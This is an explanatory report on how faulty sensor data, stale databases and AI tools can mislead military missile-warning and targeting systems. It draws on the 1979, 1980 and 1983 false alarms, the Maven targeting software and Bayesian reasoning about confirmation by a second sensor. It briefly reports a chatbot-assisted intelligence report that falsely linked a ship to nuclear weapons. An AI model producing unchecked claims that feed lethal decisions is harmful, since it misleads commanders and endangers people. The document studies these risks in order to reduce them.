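# How unreliable satellite data, missile tests and shifting politics can mislead automated military warning and targeting systems

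## How warning and targeting systems turn sensor data into decisions

Armed forces use computers to detect missile launches, to find targets in satellite and drone images, and to suggest how to respond. The computers work from measurements and stored records, and either can be wrong. In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet warning satellite to report missiles that did not exist. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a US cruise missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, that US intelligence maps apparently did not show as a school.

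A false input is data that gives a system a wrong picture of the world because it is mistaken, outdated, incomplete, forged, or true but misread. The harm it does depends partly on how far it gets through the system before a person examines it. Most military warning and targeting software is decision support, which sorts data and recommends actions while a person makes the formal decision. A smaller group of weapons can fire without further approval once a crew has switched them to automatic mode.

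### From launch to warning

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and judge whether they are an attack. One of the more detailed public descriptions of the American system is Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The command released a censored copy in November 2018, after the Nautilus Institute, a research group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director analyzes the text in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET stands for nuclear detonation). He cautions that newer rules and equipment may have replaced parts of it, so it is a better guide to the system's design than to current procedures.

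Strategic Command divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means identifying an event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, against background noise and the satellites already known to be in orbit. The command lists aurora, solar glare and interference as examples of noise. If noise has the characteristics of a launch, the sensor system or its operator may report it to the command centres.

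Infrared early-warning satellites are usually the first sensors to detect a launch. They measure the heat of a rocket's exhaust, which gives the time and place of the launch and, as the heat source moves, a rough heading. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, but its engines burn for only the first few minutes, after which the satellite has little to measure. The satellites also detect other hot objects, and Hayes mentions the afterburners of jet aircraft as an example.

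A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the distance, direction and speed of a solid object. It can follow a missile long after the engines have stopped, but the missile must first climb above the radar's horizon, which takes several more minutes for a launch on another continent. In 2011 the main American warning radars were in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Once the sensors have a track, software calculates the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time remaining, and compares the track with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

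The next step is discrimination, which Strategic Command defines as separating events that threaten US interests from those that do not, by characteristics such as location and azimuth (the compass direction of flight). Missile-defence engineers use the same word for a different task, telling warheads from decoys. Strategic Command's definition assumes that the event is real, and analysts at this step ask where a missile is heading, so a phantom launch with a plausible heading could pass. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or voice, with enough detail to show who launched what, when and from where.

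Each of these roles produces some mistaken reports. Strategic Command describes the rate as adjustable, but adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". At the detection step, for example, a crew can set the threshold low enough to catch faint rockets, but it will then also catch more glare. Raising the threshold to exclude glare increases the risk of missing a rocket. A false positive is an alarm when there is no attack or target, and a false negative is silence when there is one. At its regional warning stations, Strategic Command uses "false report" for a report of an event that did not occur and "mission failure" for a missile that should have produced a report but did not. It also lists "event mistyping", in which the missile is real but the operator puts it in the wrong category. This is not simply a false positive or a false negative, but the command treats it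 as serious because the category prompts particular actions further up the chain.

The command deliberately balances speed against certainty differently for different users. Troops within range of short-range missiles have very little time to take cover, so regional commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, in which they get reports as fast as possible and accept that more of them will be false. For warning of a nuclear attack on North America, there is "little room for error", according to the text. The difference makes sense because a needless run to the shelters takes up some minutes at a regional base, whereas a false report of a nuclear attack could lead to a nuclear launch. But the same satellites and ground station serve both kinds of warning, and Hayes worries that a regional error could spread quickly into a warning system that is now global and centralised.

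In peacetime, an operator at a regional station must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. Requiring two actions guards against accidentally sending a report, but it offers little protection against a convincing false signal because the same person, looking at the same screen, will take both actions.

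The main protection against a convincing false signal is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors using different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, must both indicate an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. Glare can trigger a false infrared detection, but it returns no radar echo. Two infrared satellites watching the same spot do not satisfy the rule. Strategic Command still wants such "stereo" coverage because two angles fix a missile's position in three dimensions.

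Sources differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Under the Strategic Command text, the operator of a single sensor can release a report. Both accounts could be right if the first report goes out on one sensor and the command centres wait for another before they act on it, which is close to how Hayes explains the rule's purpose. Incomplete coverage also limits the rule. The command rates infrared and radar coverage separately and calls either one "green" at 75 per cent of the threat area, so even a system rated green for both could have launch areas that only one kind of sensor covers.

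A person, the commander of the joint US and Canadian air defence command (NORAD), makes the final judgement on whether North America is under attack. Most of what the warning crews see is real but poses no threat to them. According to Hayes, crews at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, see between six and twenty missiles in an uneventful shift, but saw hundreds in a day during recent wars.

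### From image to target

Targeting software is used before a strike, often when no missile is in the air. A satellite or drone photographs an area, and a program trained on labelled examples marks shapes that look like launchers, vehicles or military buildings. An analyst or another program links each object to a database entry with its location and supposed function. Planners then rank the entries and match them with weapons, and an officer approves the strike.

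Machine learning is already routine at the first of these steps. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses it for much of the initial processing of satellite images, because there are far more than people can look at. Much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, depends on those images. Long wrote that the practice had "not produced risky results" so far. He was writing for a meeting on 10 February 2026, less than three weeks before the United States began a bombing campaign in Iran that relied heavily on such tools.

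The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a program for sorting drone footage. By the time of the Iran campaign, Klare reports, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single map of the battlefield. Sensor fusion is the term for combining data from several sensors into one estimate. Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a commander can go from identifying a target to acting on it within one system, by clicking on a screen.

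In late 2024 Palantir added a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to its software. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.) With Claude, users could ask the software to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the software could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Human officers are supposed to review every target before anyone gives a strike order.

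Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war. That averages about one target every three minutes, day and night, and each had to be identified correctly. The average does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the list before the war.

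Maven has also spread well beyond a few targeting cells. A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By the AI chief's count, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Not all of these users choose targets; the Marines, for example, file their situation reports through it. A shared picture saves commanders from comparing eight or nine displays, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice when one display contradicts another, and an error in it reaches everyone who works from it.

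Errors can last much longer in targeting systems than in warning systems. A false launch signal lasts minutes before radar shows whether there is a missile. A wrong database entry can go unnoticed for years, until someone puts it on a target list.

### Kinds of false input

Sometimes a failed chip or a garbled message produces a reading that doesn't correspond to anything in the outside world. Engineers can often trace such a fault afterwards, and a separate sensor with its own electronics is unlikely to repeat it.

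In other cases the sensor works properly, but a person or program misreads a true signal. Sunlight on clouds is one example, because the satellite did receive infrared light. Another is a research rocket that a crew mistakes for a weapon. Radar will show that no missile is present in the sunlight case, but it will confirm that the research rocket is in flight. Only an advance notice or the rocket's course can show whether it is a weapon.

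Skewed or stale data are mainly a problem for targeting. A program trained on images of some regions or seasons may do worse in others. A stale database entry was once correct but no longer describes the place. The entry doesn't look faulty, and the computer that retrieves it is working as intended.

Opponents forge data to cause errors, using inflatable tanks, altered images or false satellite-navigation signals. Forged data can be harder to catch than natural errors because a forger can study a system's checks and design around them.

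These kinds of error can mix, and they can enter partway through a chain, because each step's output is the next step's input. In spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons and nearly set off a US operation to board it, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Department of War. Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, said that an analyst appeared to have used a general-purpose chatbot to help write the report. It is unclear from his account whether the chatbot invented the link to nuclear weapons or repeated someone else's mistake. Either way, the officers planning the boarding received the report as intelligence.

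### How much the machines do on their own

As of December 2026, the most widely used targeting software is advisory. Maven finds, ranks and proposes targets, and an officer must approve them. That officer is the last check on a false input, so the protection depends on how well they review each proposal.

In missile warning, partly automated systems generate alerts and people decide what the alerts mean. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as using semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and Long also calls the American assessment of attacks semi-automated. Saltini and colleagues write that the system automatically generates an alert when a reading crosses a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory.

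Some defensive weapons have modes in which they detect, select and fire on targets by themselves, because a crew would be too slow. They include close-in weapon systems, which are fast-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and certain air defence batteries. The crew decides when to switch the mode on, but after that a false input can lead to a shot without any further human decision. American diplomats have cited both types of weapon in United Nations talks on classifying autonomous functions, as Saalman notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). US policy does not forbid such modes. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in force since January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its drafters deliberately left out any phrase about a human "in the loop".

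The Soviet Union built the best-known automatic element in a nuclear system, Perimeter (Perimetr in Russian), to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. Long calls it an algorithmic form of pre-delegation, meaning that leaders set in advance the conditions under which others could launch. The system was semi-automated. People had to activate it, but once they had and the conditions were met, it would enable a nuclear launch with no further action by the leadership. After activation, its safety depended on whether the data used to judge those conditions were accurate.

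Officially, people remain in charge of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and the head of Strategic Command repeated the promise to the Senate in March 2025. The Trump administration issued no new review that year, so Saalman considers the promise's status unclear, though nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese white paper a year later referred more loosely to human control over "relevant weapons systems". Indian officials have said very little about AI in nuclear systems.

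Even when a person makes the launch decision, AI may shape the information that person sees. Philip Reiner, a co-author of the primer on nuclear command, told the New York Times that no state has handed over the launch button but that AI systems now shape all the analysis behind a launch decision. His remarks appear in Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, an Arabic summary of the newspaper's report, which also mentions a warning from two Chinese military institutes that algorithms could amplify false data in a crisis. The published evidence cannot support Reiner's claim that AI shapes all the analysis. His own primer describes machine learning as having potential in launch detection, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they had to infer parts of it. Hayes has "no doubt" that AI supplements American early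 warning today, but he names no program that uses it. Long expects that an AI system would add only modestly to the existing risk of a false alarm, but he gives no error rate with or without AI.

Outsiders cannot check any of these judgements against performance. Strategic Command redacted the ten measures it uses to grade regional missile warning, and Hayes found no current public figures for how many events crews detect and dismiss each day.

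## How sunlight, faults and training data have produced false launch warnings

The fullest public figures on American missile alarms come from 1979 and 1980. After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* concentrated on those incidents but also recorded how often warning crews had to confer about a possible launch. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) compares their account with records the government has since declassified.

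When a signal suggested a launch, four command centres joined a call known as a Missile Display Conference. They were NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. They held about 1,500 to 2,000 of these calls a year. The crews judged fewer than 100 events a year to be a possible threat to North America. More serious cases went to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started precautions such as launching airborne command posts. A Missile Attack Conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

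The totals are not a count of false alarms. The senators wrote that a physical signal from outside the system prompted each of the more than 3,000 conferences. Their claim can't be literally true, because a computer fault led to the conferences of June 1980. NORAD told them that its computers or communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year. Nobody kept a record of those failures before June 1980.

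### Natural signals that resemble missiles

An infrared satellite records points of light, and software has to identify which of them are rockets. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) describes this process for the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States began launching around 1970. On the later models, a row of more than 6,000 detectors swept across the Earth every ten seconds. Onboard electronics took about 34 million brightness samples a second, discarded the dimmer and less important ones, and sent about 22,000 a second to the ground. A computer there compared successive sweeps to remove the steady background light. Many false signals remained, so it then looked for bright points that moved like missiles and compared their brightness and course with those of known missiles.

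Sunlight reflected off clouds makes a rocket harder to detect. A detector picks up reflected light from the whole patch of cloud it views, while the rocket's heat comes from a small spot within that patch. A rocket stands out more easily against a smaller patch, so Postol considers thousands of detectors, each viewing a smaller patch, essential for a satellite that looks down at the Earth's surface.

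Radar can also produce false warnings from harmless objects. On 5 October 1960, by the usual account, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack when the Moon rose into its beam. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and if the computer matches it to a pulse sent in the meantime, the calculated distance will be far too short. Officers at NORAD doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The radar was working properly, but its designers had not allowed for echoes from the Moon.

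### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's first infrared early-warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle rather than from directly above. According to Podvig (2002), *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, each satellite climbed to about 39,700 km, dropped to about 600 km on the other side of the Earth, and completed an orbit in just under 12 hours. Once a day, the high part of the orbit carried it over northern Europe, from where it could see the missile fields at the very edge of the Earth's disc.

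For the system to work, the satellite had to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where an American missile's engines burn out. At that angle its line of sight passed the edge of the Earth, so the exhaust would show up against the blackness of space. Each satellite was in the right position for about six hours a day, so four could just keep a continuous watch. The designers planned for nine because they knew that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds could blind a satellite, and they wanted several to usually see the same area so that others could take over.

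Looking at the Earth's edge was attractive mainly because it should have reduced false alarms. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that at this angle, sunlight reflected from the ground or clouds has to pass through a great deal of air to reach a satellite. They believe that the detectors also had filters admitting only infrared light at about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot exhaust shines brightly at these wavelengths, while water vapour and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere absorb most of the sunlight. However, the same air delayed detection by hiding the missile for about the first minute of its flight, until it had climbed to at least 10 km.

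There were practical reasons too. A view against black space needs less sophisticated sensors. A satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator, could have looked down on the United States, but Podvig notes that it would have been out of sight of control stations on Soviet territory. The early satellites also lasted about two years on average, so it made little sense to launch them into geostationary orbit, which was more expensive.

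On the night of the alarm, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculate that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, if extended into space, would have met the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile field so that high clouds acted as mirrors, sending far more light than usual towards the satellite. The viewing angle and the filter both relied on air to absorb unwanted sunlight, and clouds that high have little air above them, so a very bright reflection reached the detector.

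This explanation is a reconstruction, which the article itself calls a guess, but it agrees with what is known of the official inquiry. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that a high-level commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The Soviet military had accepted the system for service only in December 1982, so this was its first autumn equinox on full duty.

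Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite control centre south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack", and the count eventually reached five. Forden and colleagues suggest that the number grew because different clouds began to reflect the sun. The crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the higher command centre that he thought the alarm was false.

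He later gave several reasons. The most famous is that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and he had little faith in the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and the system had gone into service before it was fully ready. His distrust had some basis in experience elsewhere, since false alarms are more common when a warning system is new (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

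Physics Today adds that the ground radars, which Petrov trusted more, showed nothing unusual, but he can't have learned much from this at first. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so no radar could have detected a real missile until around 15 minutes into its flight.

Petrov dismissed the warning because he thought a real attack would involve more than five missiles, so he was also lucky that the false alarm was small. Forden warns in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that if the reflections had produced hundreds of false launches, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake.

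Accounts differ on what Petrov did with the alarm. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass it to his superiors. Podvig writes that Petrov could not have stopped it, because the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. In this account, Petrov's role was to tell them that the alarm was false. Petrov's recollections seem to support Podvig, since he remembered the General Staff calling him to ask for more information.

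They also differ on how close the world came to war. Forden and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" in 2000. Podvig was one of those co-authors, but he now thinks the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". Soviet plans did not rely on launching missiles as soon as a warning came in. He argues that the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, and thinks someone would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. His evidence comes largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available. Still, his account of the procedure is detailed enough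 to cast serious doubt on the popular story that one officer's decision prevented a nuclear war.

In 1984 the Soviet Union placed a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west. Like the other satellites, it viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle, and the sun could blind it. But its position was different, so a cloud reflecting sunlight at one of the others was unlikely to reflect it at the backup too. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Petrov believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the system had flaws.

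### Training data taken for a real attack

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, the warning displays at NORAD showed a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the backup centre in Maryland. Officers called a Threat Assessment Conference, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighter aircraft took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board.

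Someone had loaded a training tape into the computer that ran the warning system. The tape simulated the signals of a massive first strike and was designed to look convincing. The agreement among the four centres made the attack look more real but added no evidence, because their false data came from the same source. Within minutes, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles, so the officers cancelled the alert. The Pentagon later built a separate training facility so that nobody could load a training tape into the working computer again.

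The Soviet Union made similar mistakes. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar station in the Far East, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran the station's combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The computer sent out an alarm about a missile attack from China, which reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed, Podvig writes. In March 1979, a computer treated an American missile trajectory stored for calibration as a real one. The Soviet command did not begin the procedure for a retaliatory launch in either case.

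### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD collected data from all the sensors and sent its results to the other three command centres. To test the lines, its computers continuously sent messages with a field for the number of incoming missiles, which should normally have been zero. In 1980 a 47-cent chip began to insert the digit 2 at random. Changing some of the zeros in a four-digit number to 2 can produce 2, 200, 220, 2,000 or 2,020, all of which appeared on displays that summer. The faulty chip does not so easily explain two other readings, of 6 and 9,000 missiles.

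False numbers first appeared for a few seconds on 28 May, and nobody called a conference. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. After about two minutes, the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected anything, the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. At 2:31 a.m., the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.

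The false readings reached the Pentagon's display at 2:37, and the duty officer called a Missile Display Conference two minutes later. By 2:40 NORAD had assessed the information as false. At 2:49 the officer still raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The incident lasted 33 minutes. The senators accepted that the officer had raised the level to end the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls that explanation far too generous, since everyone on the call already believed the data were wrong.

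After the first alarm, NORAD put its computers back in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. The false missiles appeared again on 6 June. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, even though it knew by then that the system was producing errors. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, confirms that some crews started their engines but that there was no Threat Assessment Conference this time. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within four minutes of the first reading, and the lower-level conference ended soon afterwards. Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to cancel its alert.

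NORAD changed the format of the messages and switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. In a memo quoted by Time magazine, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the system "may generate ambiguous or misleading indications" from time to time. He promised that nobody would take an irreversible step on the basis of ambiguous computer data. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that he expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis if there were another false alarm. People did stop the alarms of June 1980, but they had direct satellite and radar data showing no attack, and they still spent more than half an hour on the first alarm.

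### False alerts on phones in 2026

Similar failures still occur in public warning systems. On 26 June 2026, people in the United Arab Emirates received phone alerts about "potential missile threats", with a loud siren. Iran had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the recent war, so residents had good reason to take the warning seriously. A second message soon told them to disregard it. CNA's *UAE apologises for 'incorrect' missile alerts* quotes the authorities as blaming a "sudden technical malfunction in the early warning system".

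In July, many people in central Israel received false missile warnings on their phones. The Israeli military blamed a technical malfunction, said it did not suspect an attack, and began a review, according to JNS's *Technical glitch triggers false missile warning in central Israel*.

Neither government has said exactly what failed. The most likely cause is a software or messaging fault in the public-alert system, because neither reported that a satellite or radar had falsely detected a missile. Such a fault can frighten people and may make them slower to take cover next time, but it doesn't by itself send a false attack warning to military commanders.

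### Which checks catch which errors

These cases suggest a rough guide to what each safeguard can do.

| Cause of the false alarm | Testing the equipment | Looking at the raw sensor data | Asking a different kind of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural lookalike, such as the Moon or sunlight on cloud | Finds nothing, because nothing has broken | May help, but the misleading signal is in the data | Usually exposes the error, once the other sensor has a view |
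| Failed chip or message fault | Can find the fault, though an intermittent one may not show up during the test | Exposes an error that arose after the sensor | Exposes the error if the second reading arrives by a separate route |
| Training data in a live system | Finds nothing, because the computer is working correctly | Exposes the error unless someone has altered the sensor data too | Exposes the error if the second reading arrives by a separate route |

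A second sensor of the same kind can also help distinguish launches from natural phenomena that resemble them. The Soviet designers recognised in 1984 that two widely separated infrared satellites are unlikely to receive the same reflection at the same moment. But a second satellite would not help if a chip failed in a computer that handles the data from both.

The separate route matters because one fault can imitate several sensors. On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command attributed the 2,020 land-based missiles to the American network of northern warning radars, which includes Thule, although those radars had reported nothing. The display had also shown submarine-launched missiles, which a different set of sensors was supposed to detect. An officer who checked only that screen could have concluded that two parts of the warning system had detected an attack, when both readings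 came from the same faulty chip. The 1979 training tape was even more misleading, because its makers had designed the simulated signals to agree with one another.

Most of the repairs addressed the fault that had just occurred. A separate training facility keeps practice tapes out of the warning computer but does not protect against a bad chip, and the two American alarms came less than seven months apart. Forden concludes that complex organisations with complex machinery will keep failing in new ways. The check that worked in both cases was more general, because it only required someone to compare the alarm with data directly from the satellites and radars.

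## Why most attack alarms are false, and what a second sensor adds

American warning crews conferred thousands of times about readings on their displays between January 1979 and June 1980 but called only five Threat Assessment Conferences, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*. No attack took place. Even excellent equipment could produce this record, because attacks are so much rarer than glare, faults and harmless rockets that nearly all alarms will be false.

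### Why no threshold removes every false alarm

The system reports a signal only if its strength reaches a set level, called the detection threshold. No threshold can fully separate rockets from background, because a faint rocket can be dimmer than a strong reflection. Wherever engineers set it, some rockets will fall below it and some reflections will rise above it, so Strategic Command can't bring its rate of mistaken reports to zero.

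The amount of data makes the problem worse. An older American satellite took 34 million samples each second. Suppose the noise in those samples followed a bell curve, and the threshold stood five standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread). One noise sample in 3.5 million would cross the threshold, which is about ten a second. Raising the threshold to six standard deviations would cut this to one every 30 seconds, but the satellite would then miss any rocket whose signal fell between five and six. Sunlit clouds probably produce bright spots more often than a bell curve predicts.

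The later check on how each bright point moves removes most of these detections. This check also needs a threshold, because a program that accepts only very close matches will reject a real missile on an unusual course.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Bayes' rule combines two quantities. The prior probability is how likely an attack seems before anyone takes the new reading into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is if there is an attack than if there is none. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

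*odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 1,000,000, or about one attack every 114 years. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, which is 9,900. Multiplying the prior odds of about 1 to 1,000,000 by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 100, so an alarm has roughly a 1 per cent chance of being real.

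Counting events gives the same answer. In a million hours, the crew would see about 100 false alarms and one real attack. That is only about 0.9 false alarms a year, so the sensor would seem very reliable to them.

The sensor's accuracy and the chance that an alarm is real are different things, but they are easy to confuse. This sensor stays silent in 99.99 per cent of peaceful hours, yet 99 per cent of its alarms are false. A computer's confidence rating can mislead in the same way if it measures only how closely a signal resembles a launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that the Soviet computer reported the false launches of 1983 with its "highest" confidence, while Petrov put the chance of a real attack at about 50 per cent.

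Suppose engineers lower the threshold so that the sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks but gives ten times as many false alarms. The risk of missing an attack falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The crew gets about nine false alarms a year instead of one, and each alarm has a 0.1 per cent chance of being real.

### Why regional commanders accept more false reports

Short flight times are one reason for "assured" warning. Another is that missile attacks are far more common in a regional war, so the lower threshold may be the better choice there. If the enemy fires in one hour out of every hundred, an alarm from the original sensor is about 99 per cent likely to be real. With the lower threshold, the figure is about 91 per cent. Troops take shelter needlessly a little more often, but the sensor misses fewer missiles. In nuclear warning, where the prior probability of attack is much lower,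 the same threshold gives about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. If failing to warn of a missile does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless trip to the shelter, it makes sense to sound the alarm whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1 in 1,000. But a chance that small could not justify a nuclear launch.

Regional crews can also correct their own false reports. Under the procedures Hayes quotes, a station reports first, and the Missile Warning Center then works out whether the event was real. A station that has sent a false report must immediately send a cancellation and tell the users by voice. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes an alarm of this kind at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, which ended when the missiles turned out to be part of a planned Russian exercise.

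### What a second sensor adds

In nuclear warning, a second sensor can raise the chance that an alarm is real, even if the first sensor doesn't improve. Suppose the crew in the illustration waits for another sensor of the same quality, and the two sensors' errors are independent, so a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If the second sensor also reports an attack, the crew can multiply the odds by 9,900 again, from about 1 to 100 to about 98 to 1, which makes the attack about 99 per cent likely to be real.

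But suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, perhaps because both send their data through the same faulty computer. Its report is then only about twice as probable in an attack (0.99) as after a false alarm from the first sensor (0.5), rather than 9,900 times as probable. The second report therefore raises the chance of a real attack only from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

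| Second sensor | Chance of a real attack when every sensor in use reports one | How often a false alarm gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Every 14 months |
| Independent of the first | 99% | Every 11,400 years |
| Repeats 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms | 90% | Every 1,000 years |
| Repeats 1 in 100 | 49% | Every 113 years |
| Repeats half | 2% | Every 2.3 years |

If a shared weakness makes the second sensor repeat just one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms, two matching alarms are about as likely to be false as real. Reducing the second sensor's other errors would hardly help, because nearly all the joint false alarms would come from the shared weakness.

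Engineers have to argue from the design that two sensors fail independently, for example because the sensors rely on different physics, separate computers and separate communication lines. In the best case, confirming this by counting how often both fail together would take thousands of years. A shared fault may stay hidden until it causes an alarm, as the faulty chip did in 1980.

Waiting for both sensors to agree makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, both will detect only about 98 per cent, so the risk of a miss rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Waiting for radar also leaves leaders less time to decide.

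Under NORAD's older procedures, a Threat Assessment Conference usually followed when a satellite indicated a launch and a radar confirmed it, but NORAD expressed high confidence only if more than one radar confirmed it, according to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). Separate radars protect against a fault in one station, but they use the same physics and can misread the same object. The Crimson reports that on 3 October 1979 a radar detected a rocket in orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact. Another radar tracking that rocket might have made the same mistake, but an infrared satellite would have seen no exhaust.

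Copies of a report add no evidence, but without rules for removing duplicates, a single observation could look like two. In the 2011 system that Hayes describes, sensor messages travelled by both a fast route and a slower one more likely to survive an attack, and a computer at the receiving centre deleted the duplicate. If a station reported one missile under two track numbers, it had to cancel one of them.

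### How fusion can hide a disagreement

A rule that two sensors must agree ignores how strong each signal is, so it can reject a real attack that one sensor detected clearly and the other barely missed. Sensor fusion uses more of the data. A program can combine several weak signals into a strong one, reduce the effect of noise in any single sensor, and keep working when one fails.

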